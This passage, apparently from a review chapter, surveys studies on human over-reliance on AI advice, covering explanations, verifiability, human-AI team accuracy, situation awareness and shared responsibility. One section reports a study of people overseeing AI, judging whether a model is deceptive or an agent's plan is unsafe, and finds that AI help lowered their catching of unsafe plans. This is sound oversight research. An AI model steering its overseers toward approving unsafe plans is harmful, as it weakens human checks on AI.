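Explanations often fail to reduce over-reliance on AI. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that this is because people decide, perhaps unconsciously, whether checking an AI's answer is worth the effort. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. If the explanation is as hard to follow as the task is to do, people have no more reason to check than before.

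An inequality can express this choice. Checking is worthwhile if

$$C < e \times d \times L$$

where $C$ is the cost of checking, $e$ is the chance that the AI is wrong, $d$ is the chance that a check would catch the mistake, and $L$ is the loss that catching it would prevent.

Suppose the coding agent gets 20% of tasks wrong, a careful check catches 75% of its mistakes, and each mistake that gets through costs 100 minutes later. A check then saves an average of 0.20 × 0.75 × 100 = 15 minutes. If checking means reading all the code for 20 minutes, the developer is better off accepting it unread, even though one task in five is wrong. Now suppose that the agent's explanation links each kind of charge to the line of code that handles it, and this cuts the check to 5 minutes. Checking now saves more time than it takes. (It also has to take less time than writing the function by hand, or the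 developer might as well do that.)

People can act only on the error rate they believe in, however. The same calculation for three developers gives:

| Believed error rate | Believed saving from a check | With a 20-minute check | With a 5-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.75 minutes | accepts unchecked | accepts unchecked |
| 20% (correct) | 15 minutes | accepts unchecked | checks |
| 40% | 30 minutes | checks | checks |

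The first developer skips even the short check and loses an average of 10 minutes per task. The third spends 20 minutes on a long check that saves only 15.

The inequality also shows how an explanation can backfire. If it convinces the developer that the error rate is 5% rather than 20%, the developer will stop checking, even though checking has become four times as fast. An explanation could also lower $d$, for instance by drawing attention to the lines that handle cancellations correctly. If it doesn't make checking faster, it may mainly reassure people, which would produce the pattern that Bansal and colleagues found.

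Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only its answer, while others also saw a highlighted path to the exit. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, where finding the way unaided took the most effort, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not help at any size, presumably because following them through a maze is tedious. When the path changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. The account predicts this because the higher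 payment raises $L$.

In reply to Bansal and colleagues, Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that judging reviews was so easy that explanations saved little effort, while the LSAT explanations were too complicated. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. The mazes were also an unusually favourable test for explanations, because every wrong answer came with a path that visibly broke the rules. In practice, the explanation for a wrong answer often has no visible flaw. A coding agent might write "refunds reduce the total" above code that ignores refunds, and a developer who checked only the explanation would find nothing wrong. The experiments show that people use easy-to-check evidence of a mistake when they have it, but they don't show how often an AI's explanations contain such evidence.

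*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes the stronger claim that explanations improve decisions only as far as they let people verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld compare the maze to computer science problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check, such as colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbours match. Many common explanations don't let people check the answer this way. For example, a list of the factors that led an AI to predict that a defendant will reoffend may describe the AI's reasoning faithfully, but it doesn't let a judge confirm the prediction. Fok and Weld think that faithful explanations may still help developers find faults in the AI.

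Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanations allowed people to verify the AI's answer. In all five results where the explanations allowed this, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In the other 24, people with the AI did so only three times, and in those three they did just as well without the explanations. This pattern has no exceptions, but Fok and Weld did the sorting after the results were out, and whether an explanation allows verification is partly a matter of judgement. Verification can also often confirm a right answer without being able to rule out a wrong one. If an AI supports its choice of maze exit with a path that goes through a wall, the explanation is wrong, but the exit could still be the right one.

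Designers may find this advice hard to follow. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, developers have few techniques for producing explanations that are much easier to check than the task is to do.

### Puzzles and arguments

The effort of checking may explain why written explanations can help with one task and not another. In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave students either LSAT questions or visual puzzles that involved choosing the missing picture in a pattern. Each student answered ten problems, and the AI was right on six. Some students saw an explanation written by a language model, and others saw the probability the AI gave to each answer. Students caught an error only if they rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one.

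| Task | Help with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Caught errors | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT | None | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

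On the puzzles, people shown probabilities caught more than twice as many of the AI's errors as people shown explanations. The first version of the paper concluded that explanations "substantially suppress" people's ability to recover from the AI's mistakes. It reported a highly significant difference in errors caught, but gave the same test statistic for this as for overall accuracy.

In the revised version, the difference in errors caught across the groups is not statistically significant (p = 0.055). Cohen and colleagues retitled the paper *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* and now conclude that no single form of help was consistently best. This seems right, but each group had only 20 people, who each saw four errors. The percentages therefore come from 13 of 80 errors caught with explanations and 30 of 80 with probabilities, and a larger experiment could well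 confirm the difference.

Another of their experiments gives less reason to think that explanations hide errors. In it, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the answer, and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. The explanation made them more confident, but their accuracy when the AI was wrong stayed at 33.7%. However, they had already responded to the AI's answer before they saw the explanation, so an explanation shown together with the answer might have had more influence.

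The results were much clearer for LSAT questions, where the language model's explanations helped people accept more right answers and catch more errors. One likely reason is that an LSAT question is a written argument, so people can compare the explanation with it line by line. With a visual puzzle, they have to translate the words into shapes, much as they had to trace written directions through a maze.

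The form of the explanation may be only part of the reason. The two experiments also used different AI models, and on the LSAT the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so the probabilities were a poor guide to whether an answer was right. It is also unclear why explanations helped here when they had not helped Bansal and colleagues' participants. In that earlier experiment, one of the researchers wrote a logical argument for each wrong answer, in the same style as the explanations for right ones. Flaws may be easier to see in an explanation that a language model generates for its own wrong answer.

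### Showing more of the AI's workings

Some systems show how they reached an answer instead of, or as well as, arguing for it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this with 240 people, who judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. The AI was right on 75% of the cars. One group saw a single overall verdict. Another also saw what the AI concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical data alone, with an explanation for every verdict.

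Appropriate reliance was 61.8% in the first group and 66.9% in the second. But the extra information hardly improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad. The second group followed correct advice more often than the first (77.4% vs. 67.8%), but also followed wrong advice more often (64.6% vs. 56.2%), so the difference between the two rates grew only from 11.6 to 12.8 points. Nearly all the improvement in appropriate reliance came from agreeing more often with an AI that was usually right, which is the base-rate effect described earlier.

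When the two verdicts agreed, showing them separately made people more likely to follow the advice, whether it was right or wrong. In those cases, people who saw the verdicts followed right advice 80.0% of the time, compared with 70.8% for people who did not, and wrong advice 75.0% of the time, compared with 62.5%. When the verdicts conflicted, seeing them made almost no difference.

The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its verdicts agreed. Participants could not have known this, and agreement often is a sign of accuracy outside the laboratory, so it was not unreasonable to treat it as one. But both verdicts came from the same model, GPT-5.1, which could make the same mistake twice. People who take its two verdicts as independent confirmation make a similar error to the radiologists who counted the same X-ray evidence twice.

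Citations can also lead people to accept wrong answers, because they are usually good evidence. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with CORA, an assistant that cited sources. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions when at least one citation supported its answer and on 65.8% when none did, so it makes sense to check for support. But when physicians thought a citation supported a wrong answer, they abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

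Experts may be harder to mislead, perhaps because they can check an explanation against what they already know. In experiments on diagnosing skin conditions described in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), explanations made lay people more inclined to accept the AI's advice uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

Transparency improved discrimination in an experiment where people could compare the AI's calculations with the facts. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle, and conditions such as rain could change each of these. A system called the Recommender suggested a vehicle and was right 75% of the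 time. Each student completed 100 missions with a low-transparency display, which showed only how much weight the Recommender gave each factor, and another 100 with a display that also showed its calculations. If the Recommender had overlooked the rain, for instance, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the calculation.

With the calculations on display, students accepted 91% of the right advice instead of 86%. They also decided about a second faster and reported a lower workload. Tatasciore and colleagues measured discrimination with a score called $d'$:

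$$d' = z(\text{share of right advice accepted}) - z(\text{share of wrong advice accepted})$$

Here $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, and a score of 0 means no discrimination. The average score rose from 1.81 to 2.15. This is better evidence of improved judgement than the used-car study provides, because following the Recommender more often at random would not have raised the score.

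The students still accepted about as much wrong advice as before (27% instead of 28%). They should have accepted less if the calculations made errors easier to spot, but they also became more inclined to agree with the Recommender in general, which may have cancelled out that benefit. In the inequality, the display may have lowered both the effort of checking and the error rate that people expected. Tatasciore and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment where transparency made discrimination worse, so the improvement may depend on the task and the display.

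About half the students also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence, which matched how often its advice was right. The labels made no overall difference to discrimination, workload or speed with either display.

Students did respond to the confidence labels, though. They rejected 74% of the wrong advice when the Recommender was "somewhat" confident but only 64% when it was "highly" confident. They also rejected more of the right advice when it was less confident (13% against 9%), so they told right advice from wrong about equally well with both labels. Even "somewhat" confident advice was right more often than not, so the label alone was no reason to reject it, but it could have been a useful signal to check more carefully. Students did spend longer on missions with "somewhat" confident advice, averaging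 12.0 seconds on correct decisions instead of 10.3, but the extra time did not clearly help them tell right advice from wrong.

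## From misperception to team accuracy

Explanations and confidence scores often lead people to accept more of an AI's right answers and more of its wrong ones. Whether that makes the team more accurate depends on how often the AI is right:

$$\text{team accuracy} = a\,q_1 + (1-a)\,q_0$$

Here $a$ is the AI's accuracy, $q_1$ is the person's success rate when the AI is right, and $q_0$ is their success rate when it is wrong. Someone who overestimates the AI tends to follow it more, which raises $q_1$ and lowers $q_0$. Underestimating it has the opposite effect.

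Suppose an AI reviewer judges 80 of 100 pieces of code correctly. A developer working alone is right about 85% of those 80 pieces and 40% of the other 20. When the developer can see the AI's verdicts, these rates change to 95% and 20%.

| | Right when the AI is right (80 pieces) | Right when the AI is wrong (20 pieces) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Developer alone | 68 | 8 | 76 |
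| Developer with AI | 76 | 4 | 80 |

The developer does better with the AI, gaining eight correct verdicts and losing four. But the team's score of 80 only matches what the AI would have scored alone, so the team does not achieve *complementary performance*, which means doing better than both the human alone and the AI alone.

To beat the AI, a person has to correct more of its mistakes than they introduce by rejecting its right answers:

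$$(1-a)\,q_0 > a\,(1-q_1)$$

The developer corrects four mistakes and introduces four new ones. If they had accepted every correct verdict and still caught the eight mistakes they would have caught alone, the team would have scored 88.

This condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves. A person who rejects 5% of right answers has to catch more than 20% of the mistakes of an AI that is right 80% of the time. If the AI is right 95% of the time, they have to catch more than 95% of its mistakes. (The two success rates also include cases where the advice changed nothing, which RAIR and RSR leave out.)

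### How often teams beat both the person and the AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone ($g$ = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

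The result differed significantly between two types of task. When people chose between fixed options, the team did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone ($g$ = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive ($g$ = 0.19), but it came from only 34 results and did not differ significantly from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often combines a part that needs human insight with routine filling-in that an AI does well. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice.

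Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered even more. Teams did better than either member alone when people were more accurate than the AI ($g$ = 0.46), and did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate ($g$ = −0.54). In one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks, people identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. For spotting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55%, 73% and 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust their own judgment.

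Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found a shortfall again in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a later synthesis that covers only generative AI. They used AI agents to find studies, read them and extract the results, and by October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone ($g$ = 0.53) but did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone ($g$ = −0.35). Their earlier meta-analysis had given some reason to hope that the shortfall was fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022–23.

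This does not show that the shortfall has grown. Only 54 of the experiments measured the AI alone, and without eight outliers the estimate shrinks to −0.20. The gain over people alone may be overstated, since reported gains tended to be larger in smaller experiments. The agents could also have made mistakes. When a model from another company rechecked samples of 30 papers, it agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include and found no errors in the extracted numbers, but two models can miss the same error.

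Teams did better in both comparisons when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. This fits the explanation for creative tasks, but the analysis was exploratory, and experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people alone, which Vaccaro and colleagues had not found in 2024. No such link was reported for gains over the better of the person or the AI alone, so the explanations may just have made people agree more with a stronger AI.

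*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of medical studies, found that clinicians who used a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone.

### Why a more accurate AI is harder to beat

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out when a team of a person and an AI is more accurate on yes-or-no decisions than either alone. Suppose the person never changes an answer the AI agrees with. The team is then more accurate than both if and only if, when the two disagree, the person is right more often than wrong both when they keep their own answer and when they switch to the AI's.

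They applied this to seven sets of results from clinical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis and then made a final decision. Most of the AIs were simulated. In three sets, the team was more accurate than either the clinicians or the AI alone, and the clinicians were more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the team was less accurate than the AI alone.

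Across the four failures, clinicians often overruled the AI and would have done better on average by overruling it less. They kept their first answer in 2,358 of 3,204 disagreements with the AI, and were right in only 43% of those cases. When they switched to the AI's answer, they were right 80% of the time. Campagner and colleagues attribute the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their own counts suggest something closer to the opposite.

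A strong AI is hard to beat for a simpler reason. When a person and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, the more accurate of the two is usually right, so someone who overrules a stronger AI at random will lose accuracy. In the study of knee scans, the AI was right in 284 of 507 disagreements. The radiologists kept their own answer in 91% of the disagreements where they were right, but also in 84% of those where the AI was right. They could tell the cases apart to some extent, but not well enough to make up for the AI's advantage.

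### Similar accuracy, fewer corrections

Total accuracy can stay almost the same while people catch far fewer of an AI's mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. Most were judgements that someone overseeing an AI might have to make, such as whether a model was being deceptive or whether an agent's plan was unsafe. At least three people rated each item under each condition, and the most common answer counted as the group's.

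Some people worked alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from the model Sonnet, each with a short rationale, in random order and without the model's confidence. A third set worked with Gemini, which split each task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The published figures give the following success rates:

| Condition | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | Overall |
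|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, compared with Sonnet | 76% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 84% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
| Unaided, compared with Gemini | 78% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 89% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

With either kind of help, people got many more of the cases right that the model also got right, but caught far fewer of its mistakes. Sonnet alone was right 65.3% of the time, and people with its help did worse. Gemini alone was right about 63.4% of the time, and people with its help scored about one percentage point higher than Gemini and two points higher than unaided people. That is technically complementary performance, but the margin is too small to mean much.

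The formula counts every answer equally, so the totals understate how much the loss matters in oversight. On detailed plans that were unsafe, the group's accuracy fell from 89.7% unaided to 81.2% with Sonnet's candidates and 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks, while accuracy on safe plans rose. If approving an unsafe plan is much worse than rejecting a safe one, the help could do harm even when it raises overall accuracy.

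Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. On a set of questions about deception, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people who picked a listed answer chose the right one only 11% of the time. They did not know which candidate Sonnet preferred, so they were not deferring to its ranking. Perhaps the wrong answer also came with the most convincing rationale. Gemini often left people little to work out for themselves. On one set of questions about different cultures, it had already filled in 96% of the smaller answers.

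These comparisons are observational, because Shi and colleagues recruited people for each condition in separate studies and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. They also classified items by whether the model was right when it answered alone, but the advice people saw may have differed from that answer. On two sets of factual questions, the models answering alone could search the web but the assistants could not. Still, accuracy on items the model got wrong fell by a similar amount with both kinds of help, and Rastogi and colleagues found the same kind of drop in their experiment on student grades.

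A team that always knew whether to use Sonnet's answer or the unaided group's would have been right 78.0% of the time. The two models' mistakes overlapped more with each other than with people's, so a human opinion added more than a second model would have. But it is hard to know whose answer to use. Across 260 combinations of data, confidence score and type of help, even the best automatic rule for each combination did slightly worse on average than always using the better single source.

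### Missing good advice more often than following bad advice

A quiz tournament had a much better result. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, formed nine teams from 23 experienced quiz players. In one part of the game, each team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI agents with their confidence and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI was right 59.4% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, higher than the 77.6% they would have scored by choosing a correct AI answer whenever there was one.

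Teams failed to take correct help in 3.9% of the cases where they had started with a wrong answer. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 1.7% of the cases where they could have done so. The safety judgements showed the opposite pattern, with the main loss on items the model got wrong.

But the teams were seldom tempted to give up a right answer. In 604 of the 666 cases behind the 1.7%, at least one AI had given the team's own right answer. In the 62 cases where neither had, teams were misled 12.9% of the time. Missed help was also concentrated in a few situations. If one AI repeated the team's mistake while the other had the right answer, teams rejected the correct help in 64.5% of 31 cases, or about half of all the help they missed. An AI that shares a person's mistake can therefore do harm by making them more sure of it. (The published denominators add up to more than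 the 1,440 answers the study collected, so the exact rates are uncertain.)

It probably helped that these teams knew the subject, could discuss the answers, and had two AIs whose disagreement was a warning. It probably also helped that the questions were written to expose different weaknesses in people and AI, and that the players got practice. When the AIs disagreed, the share of cases in which teams picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. Choosing between conflicting answers by the AIs' stated confidence worked hardly better than chance.

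In another part of the game, teams had to decide whether to trust an AI before seeing its answer. The AI could answer for the team unless the players muted it, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. Eight of the nine teams gained from muting, but 73% of the decisions to mute came slightly too late, often after the AI had already lost points. Muting too early was less common but a bigger mistake, because teams gave up on a useful AI an average of nearly ten questions too soon, out of 20.

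### How a better AI can lower output

People at work face a similar choice when they decide how long to check an AI's output without yet knowing whether it is right. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that an improvement in the AI can lower the team's output if people overestimate it.

In the model, a worker has $C$ hours to spend on projects. Each takes $t_0$ hours to set up and $t$ hours to review. The AI succeeds with probability $1 - e^{-\alpha s}$, where $s$ is its scale (a measure of its size and computing power) and $\alpha$ is how much scale helps with this kind of task. If the AI fails, the review fixes the project with probability $1 - e^{-t}$. The expected number of successful projects is then

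$$R = \left(1 - e^{-\alpha s - t}\right)\frac{C}{t + t_0}$$

More review makes each project likelier to succeed but leaves time for fewer of them. The worker knows $s$ but has to guess $\alpha$, and chooses the review time that would be best if the guess, $\hat{\alpha}$, were right. As long as some review seems worthwhile, that is the $t$ for which

$$t + t_0 + 1 = e^{\hat{\alpha} s + t}$$

Suppose the worker has 100 hours, each project takes an hour to set up, and the true $\alpha$ is 1. The table shows the expected number of successful projects as the AI improves.

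| AI's true success rate | Accurate belief ($\hat{\alpha} = 1$) | Overestimate ($\hat{\alpha} = 2$) | Underestimate ($\hat{\alpha} = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no help) | 31.8 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| 18% | 35.1 | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| 29% | 38.2 | 29.3 | 37.6 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 45.2 |

When the AI's success rate rises from 18% to 29%, the overestimating worker's output falls from 33.8 to 29.3, less than they would produce without AI. This worker thinks the AI now succeeds half the time, so they stop reviewing and attempt 100 projects, of which about 29 succeed. A worker with an accurate belief reviews each project for about 37 minutes, attempts 62 and completes 38. The underestimating worker spends too long on each project and so gains more slowly from a better AI, but in this model a better AI never lowers their output.

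The drop depends on how large the overestimate is. If the worker's guess is 1.5 instead of 2, output slips only from about 37.3 to 37.0 as the AI improves, and then rises again. In this example, output falls below the level without AI only if an AI that the worker expects to succeed half the time succeeds in less than 31.8% of cases. Underestimating the AI can also be the worse mistake. Once the true success rate reaches 50%, skipping the review is the best policy here, so a worker who overestimates the AI loses nothing, while one who underestimates it still wastes time.

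That last result also shows that the model is unrealistic in giving failed projects no penalty beyond the time spent on them. The ideal worker therefore hands over 100 unreviewed projects and lets half of them fail. With billing code, each failure could cause wrong bills and take hours to repair. At a true success rate of 29%, the overestimating worker has about 71 failures and the accurate one about 24, so penalizing failures would make overestimation look considerably worse.

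The model also assumes that a review is equally likely to succeed whether the project was easy or hard for the AI. In Shi and colleagues' study, unaided people were right about only 36% of the items the AI models got wrong, compared with more than 75% of the rest. If reviewers struggle with the same cases as the AI, the extra checking prompted by an accurate belief would fix fewer of the AI's failures than the model predicts, which would reduce the benefit of that belief.

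Qi and Wang show that a firm's profit can rise when a worker slightly underestimates the AI. Firms usually pay for each use, and a worker who ignores that cost takes on more projects, with less review, than the firm would like. A worker who underestimates the AI slightly uses it less often and reviews more. In that case, correcting the worker's belief would benefit the worker but not the firm.

Finally, the worker's guess never changes, however many projects fail. Qi and Wang defend this by pointing out that AI systems change quickly, their performance varies between tasks, and people may never learn whether advice they rejected was right. Their defense is more convincing for jobs where feedback is slow or missing than for jobs where people soon see the results, as the quiz players did.

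## Shared awareness when people and AI act together

In most of the experiments so far, an AI gave advice and a person decided what to do with it. When both act on the same task, each can also change the situation the other is working in. Suppose a developer rewrites the part of the billing program that records refunds, while a coding agent writes the part that adds up the totals. The developer records a $40 refund as −40, but the agent's code is written to subtract a positive number. A member who paid $40 and got $40 back now has a total of 40 − (−40) = $80 instead of $0. Both parts are meant to make refunds lower the total. The bill is wrong because the developer didn't know how the agent's code would treat refunds, and the agent had no information about the new format.

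### What members of a team need to know

The National Academies use two definitions from Endsley's work. *Team situation awareness* is the degree to which every member has the awareness that their own responsibilities require, so it is incomplete if the member who needs a piece of information lacks it, even if a teammate has it. *Shared situation awareness* is the degree to which members have the same awareness of what more than one of them needs to know. The developer and the agent both need to know the refund format, but perhaps only the developer needs to know when the client expects the program.

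Endsley's *Supporting Human-AI Teaming* divides this knowledge into awareness of the taskwork, the agent and the teamwork. In the billing example, taskwork awareness would include knowing which kinds of charge the program handles so far. Agent awareness would include knowing what the coding agent is doing and what it does badly. Teamwork awareness would include knowing that the agent is writing code that depends on the refund format. A developer who understood the program and the agent very well could still cause the $80 bill by not knowing about that dependency.

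Endsley also distinguishes transparency from explanation. *Transparency* shows what an AI is doing now and what it will do next, such as "writing the totals function, which will subtract refunds". An *explanation* mainly describes why something has already happened. She argues that transparency supports situation awareness better, while explanations build the mental model that a person brings to later tasks. The National Academies take a similar view of work under time pressure, when people have little chance to study an AI's reasoning. They think both could affect the decision at hand when people have more time.

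The distinction is less clear in experiments. The National Academies' evidence for transparency includes a study by Mercado and colleagues (2016), in which adding an AI's reasoning to a basic display raised correct use of the AI by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding its uncertainty raised correct use by a further 2% and correct rejection by a further 14%. Unlike many of the explanations in earlier experiments, these additions helped people both accept right advice and reject wrong advice. But the AI's reasoning answers a "why" question, so the result supports showing some explanations before a decision as well as afterwards.

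### Explanations during a shared task

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) studied people working with an AI in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things. The task was to build a house from 89 objects. The AI could gather materials and make some of the parts, but only the person could build. The person could see the AI's view of the game but could not send it messages.

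The researchers compared three displays. The first gave no explanation. The second gave a *status explanation*, a short phrase stating what the AI had decided to do. The third showed a *decision tree*, a diagram of the AI's rules with the active branch highlighted.

In the first study, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display and answered SAGAT questions every two minutes. In the second, 30 people with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft built the house with the AI three times, once with each display, and the researchers timed them. The table shows the effects compared with no explanation.

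| Measure | Status explanation | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the current state | no clear change | no clear change |
| Understanding the AI's decisions | better | better |
| Predicting what the AI would do | no clear change | better |
| Novices' building time | faster | no clear change |
| Experts' building time | slower (both displays combined) | slower (both displays combined) |

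The decision tree improved awareness the most but made neither group faster. Experts were slower when the AI displayed both its own rules and its guess about what they were doing. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts could already anticipate a cooperative AI, so reading about its rules took more attention than it was worth.

This is plausible, but the two studies measured awareness and performance under different conditions. People in the first study only had to watch, whereas those in the second had to build a house and probably had less attention to spare for a diagram. Paleja and colleagues did not test awareness in the second study because the interruptions could have affected performance, so it is unclear whether people failed to take in the decision tree or took it in and found it useless. Many of the awareness questions were also about the AI's rules, which the tree displayed.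 Knowing those rules is agent awareness, and it may not help someone decide when to stop gathering wood and start on the roof.

The difference between novices and experts needs confirmation too. Paleja and colleagues divided people into 13 novices and 17 experts after finding that their speeds at building the house alone fell into two clusters, and the slowdown among experts was barely statistically significant. There is stronger evidence that people's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to its value. Participants rated the AI with the decision tree as more intelligent than the AI without explanations, and their working relationship with it as better, although the tree did not speed up the work.

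### Judging the situation before the AI's recommendation

Another way to support awareness is to show people the situation itself. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh asked people to decide whether a spacecraft should land a probe on Mars. Ninety people worked with an AI whose recommendations were always right, and another 90 worked with one that was right 60% of the time and failed in particular weather. Each person judged ten landings.

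Some participants first saw the positions of navigation satellites, the weather and the angle of entry, and judged whether conditions were safe. Some of them also had to answer questions about each item. Participants who skipped this step went straight to charts of the proposed landing. Everyone then made a provisional decision, saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision.

The researchers measured shared awareness by how often the provisional decision matched the AI's recommendation. When the AI was always right, the two matched about 60–85% of the time for people without the background information and 80–95% of the time for people with it. After everyone had seen the recommendation, agreement averaged about 90% with or without the information.

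With the less accurate AI, the background information had no significant effect on how often people's provisional decisions matched the AI's recommendations, but it made people less likely to end up agreeing with the AI when it was wrong. Even the people who engaged most with the information accepted roughly 40% of the wrong recommendations. People who had the information also reported more effort and mental demand.

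Agreement is a weak measure of shared awareness. A person and an AI may both approve a dangerous landing, the person because they overlooked a dust storm and the AI because it misjudged the storm's effect. When the AI is always right, the rate of agreement equals the person's accuracy. The reduction in over-reliance is more useful evidence because it is measured by comparing people's final decisions with the facts.

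The researchers describe their method as changing the order in which people see information, but the experiment did not isolate order. No group saw the background information after the recommendation, and even people without it made a provisional decision first. The benefit may instead have come from having more information. People in the informed groups also learned the AI's assessment of the conditions, which was always correct, even when its recommendation was wrong. This gave them a clue that a recommendation might be bad. The researchers also say in the abstract that the method calibrated trust accurately, but the results show no significant effect of the information on trust.

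### Getting to know an AI teammate

People can also learn about an AI before working with it. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025), 60 people each flew an aircraft in a simulated surveillance mission while an AI flew another. The team had to identify targets and weapons. Identifying a weapon meant flying within its range, and the AI's aircraft could withstand more damage, so it made sense to leave much of the dangerous work to the AI.

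Twenty people read a six-page document about the AI's rules, strengths and weaknesses. Another 20 practised with the AI for one round. The remaining 20 learned only its general purpose and how to command it. Everyone then flew four missions of four minutes each, with pauses for a total of 48 SAGAT questions.

Awareness scores were similar whether people had read the document, practised or done neither, and so were average mission scores, at 1,287, 1,295 and 1,275 points respectively. But people who had read the document or practised were more likely to send the AI to identify weapons, especially in the first two missions. The others moved towards the same strategy later.

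The awareness questions may not have measured what people had learned. They covered details such as each aircraft's position and damage, whereas familiarisation mainly taught people what the AI was good at and therefore who should do what. A three-question quiz about the AI's behaviour came closer to testing this. The two familiarised groups averaged about 1.85 correct answers and the others 1.50, but with so few questions and people, the difference was not significant.

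Adopting a sensible division of work sooner did not clearly raise scores, partly because people who had read the document tended to leave all the dangerous work to the AI. This kept their own aircraft safe and typically earned about 1,300 points, but the AI could not identify every weapon in time by itself, so they missed the large bonus for finishing early. People who had practised were more willing to experiment, though they also reported more effort and frustration. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documents with practice, which seems sensible, but they did not test the combination.

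### Who is responsible for what

A team can have all the information it needs and still fail because its members have mismatched commitments, or wrong ideas about who will do what. *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) explains that commitments help people act together by making a partner's behaviour easier to predict. For example, if the developer assumes that the agent will convert the refunds to the right format, but the agent's instructions don't cover this, the conversion may never happen.

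An agent's behaviour can create such expectations without anyone stating them. Wang and colleagues describe a study in which a more intrusive system made people interact with it more, but also made them expect more valuable advice. Similarly, a developer might assume that a coding agent that often interrupts with comments is looking out for every kind of mistake, and could then take its silence about the refunds as approval.

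Unclear responsibility can also lead to *free-riding*, or *social loafing*, in which people put less effort into a shared task than they would alone. Cymek and colleagues (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested this with 42 students who searched 320 images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, while the others checked boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The marks were perfect for the first 240 boards, but the robot missed five defects in the last 80.

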